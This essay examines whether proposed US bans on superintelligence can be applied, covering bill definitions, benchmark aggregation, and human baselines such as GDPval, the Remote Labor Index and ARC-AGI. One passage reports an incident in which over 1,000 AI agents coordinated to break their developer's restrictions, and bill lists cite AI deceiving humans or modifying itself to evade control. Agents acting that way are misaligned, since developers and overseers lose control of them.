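# Can a Limit on AI Be Defined by Benchmarks or by Comparison with Humans?

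## What would a law that forbids AI from outperforming humans have to measure?

A capability ceiling is a rule that forbids AI systems whose abilities exceed a stated level. Since 2025, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed ceilings based on human performance, which would forbid AI that outperforms humans on most or nearly all cognitive tasks. AI above that level is usually called superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level, at which AI is about as capable as a person across most tasks. There is no agreed test for either level.

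An AI model is the program that results from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on examples. A system, such as a chatbot or a software agent, is a model together with the instructions, tools and other software around it. Researchers measure how good a system is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the percentage of tasks that the system got right. To judge whether a system that scores 80% is better than people, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the result that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions.

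People who want a ceiling on AI fear what might happen if systems exceeded it before anyone knew how to control them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues name human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse as the risks. President Donald Trump rejects such limits. Common Dreams reported that since September 2026 he has had his administration write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the official American term now covers systems as simple as spam filters.

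### The wordings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly describes it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but a few paragraphs later refers to AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", omitting "vastly". The omission hardly matters in a strategy paper, whose readers need only a rough idea of the subject, but in a law it would lower the threshold at which an AI system is forbidden.

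The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The sentence that people signed doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes the goal of leading AI companies as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". An AI that outperformed every living person at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligence under the press release's definition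 but would fall well short of the description above the Statement.

Two bills in the United States are more detailed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets all three of these conditions: it can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives; it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"; and it can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control. The bill would not forbid such AI, but would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme's duties would include helping Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and drawing up options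 for preventing or managing it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause Advanced AI Development*, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out AI that only matches humans. When the lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 September, their new press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". According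 to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

| Text | Compared with | How much better | Over how much | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | "humans" | "vastly better" | "nearly all cognitive tasks" | nothing |
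| Future of Life Institute, context paragraph, October 2025 | "all humans" | "significantly outperform" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | nothing |
| Hardin, press release for the Statement | "all humans" | "outperforming" | "most cognitive tasks" | nothing |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | "human" performance | "match or exceed" | "most domains or tasks" | autonomy and self-modification, both required |
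| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | "human" performance | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | power to disempower humanity, sufficient alone |
| Press release in the Orlando Advocate, 23 September 2026 | "human" performance | "exceeds" | "most domains" | power to destroy or disempower humanity, sufficient alone |

### What each change lets in

The obvious objection to the summary of 3 September is that it covers human-level AI, and its wording does. Superintelligence generally means AI beyond AGI, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, and AGI means AI that could equal human reasoning. A system that equals people "matches" them, so a ban on AI that matches people bans AGI.

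"A broad range" lowers the threshold further, because a broad range need not be a majority. A system that matches people at translation, programming, exam questions and drafting contracts could fairly be said to cover a broad range of tasks, even if it fails at many others. On that reading, the ban would arguably reach products that companies already sell. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call, and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. A cautious legislator might still choose "match" deliberately, because a rule that applies only once AI is better than people takes effect rather late. That is an argument for banning AGI, though, and it would be clearer to present it as one.

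The revision of 23 September raises the threshold in two ways. A hypothetical system might beat ordinary professionals at 40 tasks on a list of 100, equal them at 20 and do worse at 40. The wording of 3 September covers this system because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which is a majority and surely a broad range. On this list, the later wording does not cover it, because the system exceeds people at only 40 tasks.

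The Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September compares AI with humans in nearly the same words as S. 2938, but in the summary, matching humans is sufficient by itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition in S. 2938 also requires autonomy, which a system that only answers questions lacks, however well it answers them. Self-modification is part of their definition of superintelligence, whereas the bill of 23 September lists a system's capacity to modify its own functions as one of several "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

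Sanders and Casar also give an alternative ground for the ban, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. This ground defines superintelligence by what a system could bring about, without comparing it to humans, so a system could qualify even if it performed worse than experts at most tasks. It raises different measurement problems.

Perhaps the least noticed gap in both bills is that they refer only to "human cognitive performance", which could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or a record holder. The Statement and its press release use "all humans", which sets the bar at the best person in the world at each task. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, predicts in Hardin's press release that AI could soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks". Such a system would not be superintelligence by the definition later on the same page, but it might well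 be under the bill of 23 September.

It is easy to leave these qualifiers out. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*, published by the Los Angeles Times, describes the bill as forbidding a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without mentioning how many tasks or domains. That is adequate for a news story, but an inspector can't begin to assess a particular system until someone restores the qualifiers and turns them into numbers.

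### From a phrase to a measurement

Suppose a law forbids any AI system that "outperforms human experts at most cognitive tasks". None of the texts above uses exactly this wording, but it is typical of them, and it is more specific than the bills because it at least specifies experts. To apply it, someone has to fix every term in a condition like this one:

Σ w(t) · [ s(t) > h(t) + m ] > q

For each task t on a list, s(t) is the system's score, h(t) is the experts' score, and m is the margin by which the system must be ahead. The square bracket equals 1 when the system is ahead by more than m and 0 otherwise. Each task has a weight w(t), and the weights add up to 1, so the sum is the weighted share of tasks on which the system is ahead by more than m. The law applies when that share exceeds q. Since every score has some error, the law must also set the level of certainty with which the inspector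 must show that the share exceeds q.

Taken literally, "most" sets q at one half. "Essentially all" puts q near 1, though reasonable people could choose 0.9 or 0.99. "A broad range" doesn't specify q at all. "Exceeds" sets m to zero, while "significantly" and "vastly" set it above zero without giving a figure.

Before anyone can write down s(t), they have to decide what counts as the system. Hawley and Blumenthal define an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", but they do not use that term in their definition of superintelligence. There they write of "artificial intelligence", a technology that can "enable a device or software" to match people. The comparison therefore seems to cover anything that could be built with the technology, which is much harder to test than one model. A system may also have many parts. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they pointed to an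 incident in July 2026 in which, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Agents working together may solve problems that one agent cannot. If a thousand agents count as one system, it is unclear whether the fair comparison is with one expert or with a firm of a thousand employees.

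A model's score can also depend on the test set-up, including the instructions it gets, whether it has a web browser or a calculator, and whether it has a minute or an hour to work. An inspector must choose one set-up or require the best one that anyone can find. S. 2938 and the summary of 3 September are closer to the second option, since both include AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the abilities in question.

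The law would have to make the same choices about the humans. "Experts" might mean people with a licence, the top tenth of a profession or the best specialist alive. It might mean one of them working alone or a team with a library and a week to work. People also do better with tools, so if an inspector lets the system use a search engine but forbids the experts to use one, the test partly measures the search engine. The law would also have to define which aspects of the work count as performance. If a system writes a legal brief exactly as good as a lawyer's in a thousandth of the time, it has outperformed the lawyer on speed but tied on quality.

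The list of tasks probably matters most, though drawing it up looks like clerical work. "Cognitive" excludes lifting boxes, but it is less clear whether it excludes surgery or looking after a toddler, which take both judgment and manual skill. Hawley and Blumenthal require the list to include tasks "related to decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors", but otherwise none of the definitions provides a list or specifies who should write one. Tasks also have no natural unit. Programming can count as one task or five thousand, and dividing it more finely gives it more weight unless the weights correct for this. Both bills use the phrase "domains or tasks", and counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. Suppose a list has 100 tasks in five domains, with 60 of the tasks in programming. A system that outperforms people at those 60 and nothing else outperforms them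 at most tasks, but in only one domain out of five. The word "or" seems to favour a prosecutor, who would count tasks, over a defence lawyer, who would count domains.

The law would have to specify the margin and the level of certainty together, because whether a test proves a violation depends on both. Suppose experts average 70% on a 100-question benchmark and the system scores 75%. If the questions are treated as a sample of all those that could have been asked, the usual 95% interval for the system's score runs about 8.5 points either way, from 66.5% to 83.5%. That range includes the experts' 70%, so a regulator cannot conclude with that confidence that the system "exceeds" them. But if the law forbids systems that "match" experts and allows a five-point margin, any score above 65% counts as a match. The whole interval lies above 65%, so the same test proves a violation. With 1,000 questions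 and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between about 72% and 78%, and the regulator could also conclude that the system exceeds the experts if their 70% average were exact. It will not be exact, because it comes from a sample of people.

The choice between "match" and "exceed" determines how the law treats every system that scores close to the human level, not only the rare one that ties it exactly. A system may spend some time near that level as it improves through the human range. An inspector also has to repeat the comparison for each task on the list, and a long list will contain many close results.

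### Who would fill in the numbers

A statute need not contain all of this itself. Legislators often write a general phrase and leave an agency to work out the details, and Sanders and Casar would create both a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a board of experts to advise it. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the definition has no test attached. But the officials who picked the tasks and the human reference would in effect decide what the law forbids, and the 100-task example above suggests that they could decide it either way while still following the law's wording. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have had a similar worry about a simpler matter, the definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system". They would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

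How much the gaps matter depends on the legal consequences of meeting the definition. Under S. 2938, a wrong judgment about superintelligence would put an error in a report to Congress. That bill's fines of at least $1,000,000 a day apply to developers who stay out of the testing programme or deploy their systems without taking part in it, and a developer can tell whether it has done that. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same judgment could send a person to prison for up to 20 years, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of the system. Anyone facing that risk will want to know beforehand whether a system meets the definition.

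Each bill contains one number that an engineer can check, a count of the computing operations used in training. S. 2938 applies its testing duties to systems above 10^26 operations, and the Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan reports, pauses work on systems at 10^25 or more. Neither number is part of the definition of superintelligence, which depends on comparison with humans or, in the Sanders–Casar bill, on the power to destroy or disempower them.

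## What does "most tasks" mean when a system is brilliant at some and poor at others?

Current AI systems are far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others, so whether a system can do "most tasks" can depend on which tasks are counted. On the launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The same model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test.

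These figures are the developer's own and should be read with care. The tests differ in difficulty, and people might score below 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. A low score shows a weakness relative to humans only if humans have done the same work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* provides that comparison by reporting how recent models did on real freelance projects. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

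The pattern of strengths and weaknesses also changes between models. On a test of reading sheet music, scored from 0 to 1, OpenAI reports 0.19 for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.84 for GPT-6 Astra. On LifeSciBench, a biology test, the same two models score 59.9% and 60.3%.

People often call such an uneven profile jagged. The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers deliberately included one task that was beyond the AI of the time, which they found hard to design. Consultants working alone got it right 84% of the time, and those using AI only 60–70% of the time, according to *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post on One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers. The consultants who used AI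 evidently could not tell that the task was beyond it.

### One profile, several verdicts

Suppose a regulator tests a system in five domains and sets the human level at 100 in each. The system scores 300, 250, 120, 60 and 20. Its mean score is 150, well above the human level. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, gives low scores more influence and comes to about 102, barely above the human level. If the regulator counts domains instead, the system is ahead in three out of five, which is "most".

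Now suppose the weakest domain is visual work, and an official splits it into three domains for drawing, reading diagrams and following maps. The system scores 20 in each. It is now ahead in three of seven domains, which is not "most", although the system has not changed.

| Way of combining the scores | Five domains | Seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 113 |
| Median | 120 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 102 | 64 |
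| Mean, with every score capped at 100 | 76 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 20 |
| Domains above human level | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 |

The bills in Congress refer to "most domains", which calls for a count, but averages still matter because each domain contains many tasks, and someone has to combine the scores on those tasks before counting the domains. The domain where the system scored 120 might consist of ten tasks, with scores of 210 on four and 60 on six. The mean is 120, so the domain counts as a win for the system even though people are better at most of the tasks in it.

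Another drawback of the plain mean is that a large strength can offset any number of weaknesses. If the system's best score doubled to 600, its mean would rise to 210 without any improvement elsewhere. The meaning of a score of 300 is also unclear. A system can be three times as fast as a person, but if experts answer 90% of exam questions correctly, no system can be three times as accurate. Counting wins avoids this problem, but it treats a narrow lead the same as an enormous one.

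### A list from psychology

An agency could avoid some of these disputes by adopting a list that predates the argument about AI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take their list from human intelligence testing. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They base their measurement on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of test and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well.

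"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from the theory. Each is worth 10% of the total, and the paper counts a system that reaches 100% as AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
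| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 earned more than half of the marks, but full marks in only two of the ten abilities. A lawyer could therefore use the same table to argue either that it was over halfway to human level or that it fell short of people in most domains.

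Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. If the first four abilities in the table, which are roughly what schools examine, counted for 20% each and the other six shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 79%. The weights of the smaller tests within each ability are a choice too. Drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds counts for 1% of the total, and knowledge of all the natural sciences counts for 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

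According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, the list benefits from having its ten abilities fixed in advance by psychological theory. Nobody can narrow it after seeing a system's results without openly revising it, and a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable subset. But the audit distinguishes the theory, whose categories psychologists settled long ago, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and what weights to use, which were set in 2025.

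Categories derived from people may also be unsuitable for machines. A short battery of tests can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what a colleague said yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so an AI system's good result on one test is weaker evidence of how it would do on tests it hasn't taken.

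Engineers can partly compensate for that missing memory by giving a model the record of its earlier work each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness, because they become expensive and eventually fail when a task builds on weeks of experience. A regulator concerned with what a system can do in practice might reasonably count a workaround whenever it succeeds. Two inspectors who agreed on every task and its weight could therefore still score the same system differently if only one of them counted workarounds.

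The score caps each ability at 10%, so brilliance in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory, as in the capped row of the earlier table. The cap also means the score cannot measure how far a system surpasses people, which is a more basic limitation when the score is used as a ceiling on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but attach no number to it.

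### Every possible task

A more ambitious approach would do without a list and test a system on everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat a task as an environment in which a system acts and receives rewards, and they add up its performance over all environments that a computer program could produce:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

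Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward the system collects there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody has to choose the tasks, and the formula doesn't refer to humans, though one could in principle use it to calculate a person's score for comparison.

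Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, however. There are infinitely many environments, and no general procedure finds the shortest program for each. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation could at best approach the true value the longer it ran. They accept that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

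People could dispute even an exact calculation, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a new language shortened the program for one environment by ten bits and left another's unchanged, the first environment's weight relative to the second would increase 1,024-fold.

It is also hard to see why a legislature would want these weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Simplicity is a poor guide to what matters in a law about dangerous AI, whatever its merits in science. A program for noughts and crosses is far shorter than one that simulates a hospital or a stock exchange, so the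 game would get vastly more weight.

### Two samples of paid work

A legislature would more likely start from a list of jobs. It could take the tasks in each job from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and weight them using official wage statistics. OpenAI's researchers used both sources to build a benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From these they selected 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, classified tasks as digital or not.

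Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as producing a report, a spreadsheet or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by AI and by a human. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that later model. OpenAI designed the test and published the score, but if the score is taken at face value, GPT-5.5 matches experienced professionals on most of these tasks.

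*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sampled paid work differently and got a very different result. Its final set contains 240 past projects bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers spent a mean of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent, a model with software tools that let it carry out a project by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, reported success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

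GPT-5.5 equals or beats professionals on 84.9% of one sample of paid digital work and on 6.3% of another. Both benchmarks count ties in the AI's favour, so ties do not explain the gap. The type of work probably explains much of it. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share and that AI does well, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own benchmark more often require a system to produce and check images, sound or 3D models. In the original study, evaluators found 35.7% of the AI's submissions incomplete and 17.6% spoiled by corrupted files.

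The difference in length is a less convincing explanation than it seems, because the Center for AI Safety found that within the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate does not fall on projects that take humans longer. How the work is judged may matter more. A GDPval expert ranks pieces of work against one another, while a Remote Labor Index evaluator also asks whether a client would accept the result, so a single serious defect can make an otherwise attractive project fail.

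A regulator could try to settle the matter by pooling the two benchmarks, but the result would depend on how many tasks each contributes. With GDPval's public set of 220 tasks and all 240 freelance projects, GPT-5.5 matches professionals on about 44% of the combined list. With all 1,320 GDPval tasks, assuming the model does equally well on the unpublished ones, the figure is about 73%. The model passes the halfway mark only if GDPval carries more than about 56% of the weight, and a phrase like "most cognitive tasks" gives no basis for choosing a weight of 60% over 50%.

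Both samples also leave out much of the work people do. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, unwritten know-how or proprietary software, and its instructions contain all the context that a worker would normally have to find out. The Remote Labor Index omits tutoring, project management and other work that requires a client or a team, and covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that make progress on both benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but say the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over an entire digital profession. A law that also counted skilled manual work as cognitive would add tasks at which AI is weak, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in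 unstructured environments.

A longer and more varied list would represent human work better, but it would be expensive to mark. Each GDPval comparison took an expert over an hour, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the freelance projects, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the figure from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open that model in the right program to notice this, which is the kind of task that current AI does badly.

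### When the weights stop mattering

Supporters of a ceiling have a good reply to much of this. If a system is better than people at every task on the list, changing the weights or splitting one task into three makes no difference. Even if people are still better at some tasks, the choice among reasonable weighting schemes doesn't affect whether the system outperforms them on "most" tasks, as long as the tasks where people lead carry less than half the weight under every such scheme.

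Suppose there are ten domains and officials may give each a weight of between 5% and 20%. Any two domains can carry at most 40% of the total, so a system that leads in eight is always ahead on most of the list by weight, and a system that leads in only two never is. If the system leads in three to seven domains, officials can reach either verdict by choosing the weights.

Wording the law as "essentially all" tasks narrows this middle range. If a system must be ahead on more than 95% of the list to be banned, one lagging domain with a weight of at least 5% keeps it legal. People would then argue about which domains belong on the list rather than how much each one counts. A developer could also exploit the rule by leaving one ability undeveloped. GPT-4 scored zero on auditory processing, and if hearing were one of the ten domains, a system with superhuman reasoning but no hearing would remain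 under the limit.

If the list has no important gaps, the reply therefore works for superintelligence as Bostrom described it, which greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. It helps much less with a rule meant to stop development earlier, at "most domains" or "a broad range" of them, because a system could reach that point and still have large weaknesses. It is uncertain how long systems will stay in the disputed range. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, partly because the evaluators gave the newer models better software and more resources. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mark for mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10%, but the mark for storing long-term memories stayed at zero.

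## Which humans is the system compared with?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with experienced professionals, but the bills don't specify which humans to compare it with. The comparison could be with anyone from the average adult to the best person alive, or with a whole firm. A legislature would also have to decide whether these people may use AI themselves.

### From the average adult to everyone alive

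The average adult is the most natural reading of "human", but is a weak reference for skilled work. Most adults can't interpret an X-ray, so a system could beat the average at it and still be useless to a hospital. Researchers usually choose a slightly more educated group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult", which sounds similar but could mean a university graduate. Both groups are still weak references for skilled work, because neither would be much better than the average adult at interpreting an X-ray.

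In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compare AI systems only with people who have the relevant skill. On their scale, called Levels of AGI, they rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
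| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than all humans |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with. For writing in English, those people are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence. In 2023, they placed ChatGPT at the lowest level in the table.

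The word "skilled" makes a large difference. Suppose 2% of adults can sight-read music, and a system does it better than only a tenth of those who can. That puts it at the 10th percentile of skilled adults, well short of Competent. But it also beats the 98% who can't sight-read, so it is ahead of 98.2% of all adults.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that was superhuman at law, medicine and engineering would therefore not qualify if it only reached the 85th percentile of interior designers. The comparison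 is inconsistent, however, because a footnote on the same page describes the threshold as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and the best member of a profession is far above its 90th percentile.

The phrase "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", in the Future of Life Institute's press release, has two readings. It could mean that the system beats everyone alive at the same majority of tasks, or that it beats each person at a majority of tasks, which could differ from person to person.

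Suppose three people and a system each attempt three tasks. Each person scores 90 at their own speciality and 20 at the other two tasks, and the system scores 60 at all three. The system beats each person at two of the three tasks, so it satisfies the second reading, but it isn't the best at any task. Current systems may well satisfy the second reading already on a list like GDPval's, because nobody has trained in more than a few of its 44 occupations. The institute presumably meant the first reading, but a court would have to decide.

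A group is usually harder to beat than its typical member. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the headline comparison is between a single model and the median forecast of a group. The median discards extreme guesses in either direction, which gives the group an advantage. Pooling the forecasts of several models would make the comparison fairer.

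### What did people score on ARC-AGI-2?

The benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how much the verdict can depend on which humans the system is compared with, even when the tasks stay the same. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, so there is no skilled profession to compare the system with.

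*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 407 people with varied backgrounds. The results table published at launch by ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmark, gave the human panel an average score of 60%. It also gave the panel a score of 100%, because each task had been solved by at least two people.

The 100% figure is a result of how the designers chose the tasks, not a score that anyone achieved. About nine or ten people tried each task, and the designers kept a task for the test sets only if at least two of them solved it. A task could meet this rule even if few people can solve it. If only one person in nine could solve a certain task, a group of nine would still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time.

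The human average is also uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a chart in the technical paper that people averaged 53% or less on the hidden tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. Chollet and colleagues give 66% when they pool all attempts and 75% when they aggregate the results by task. The post suggests that a large set of easier training puzzles raises the 75% figure. It also cites scores of 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. The table below adds an imaginary system that scores 70%.

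| Human reference | Human result | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Imaginary system (70%) | Gemini Deep Think (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the hidden tasks, LessWrong estimate | 53% or less | about level | ahead | ahead |
| Average in the launch table | 60% | behind | ahead | ahead |
| All attempts pooled | 66% | behind | ahead | ahead |
| Results aggregated by task | 75% | behind | behind | ahead |
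| At least two people solved each task | 100% | behind | behind | behind |

No system can exceed the figure in the last row, so a law that forbade AI from "exceeding" that panel would never apply. Even a system that scored 99% would fall below it. The panel is effectively a team that gets credit for a task whenever two of its members succeed, and nobody has to identify which answers are correct.

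I would not treat the average as a pure measure of human ability either.

Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, plus $115–150 for attending. As noted in the LessWrong post, they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles quickly. Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on was recorded as having failed it.

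### How researchers make a baseline

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, and the foundation has published unusually full details of how it tested people on them. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they completed, and had one attempt at each game. The foundation gave people and AI the same information.

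ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people completed each game. In its public data, which cover 25 of the games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs. At first ARC Prize compared AI with the second-best human on each level of a game. It found that one lucky early choice could set the standard, so it switched to the median player. This switch and a change to the cap on scores raised results by only about half a percentage point. But if a statute had referred to "the human baseline" of this test, ARC Prize, a private foundation, would have changed the law by updating its scoring rules.

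ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels with the more favourable of two software set-ups. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes Astra's result more impressive as a comparison with ordinary people. In one public game, for example, only two of 14 players reached the end, so the median for its last level is based on those two.

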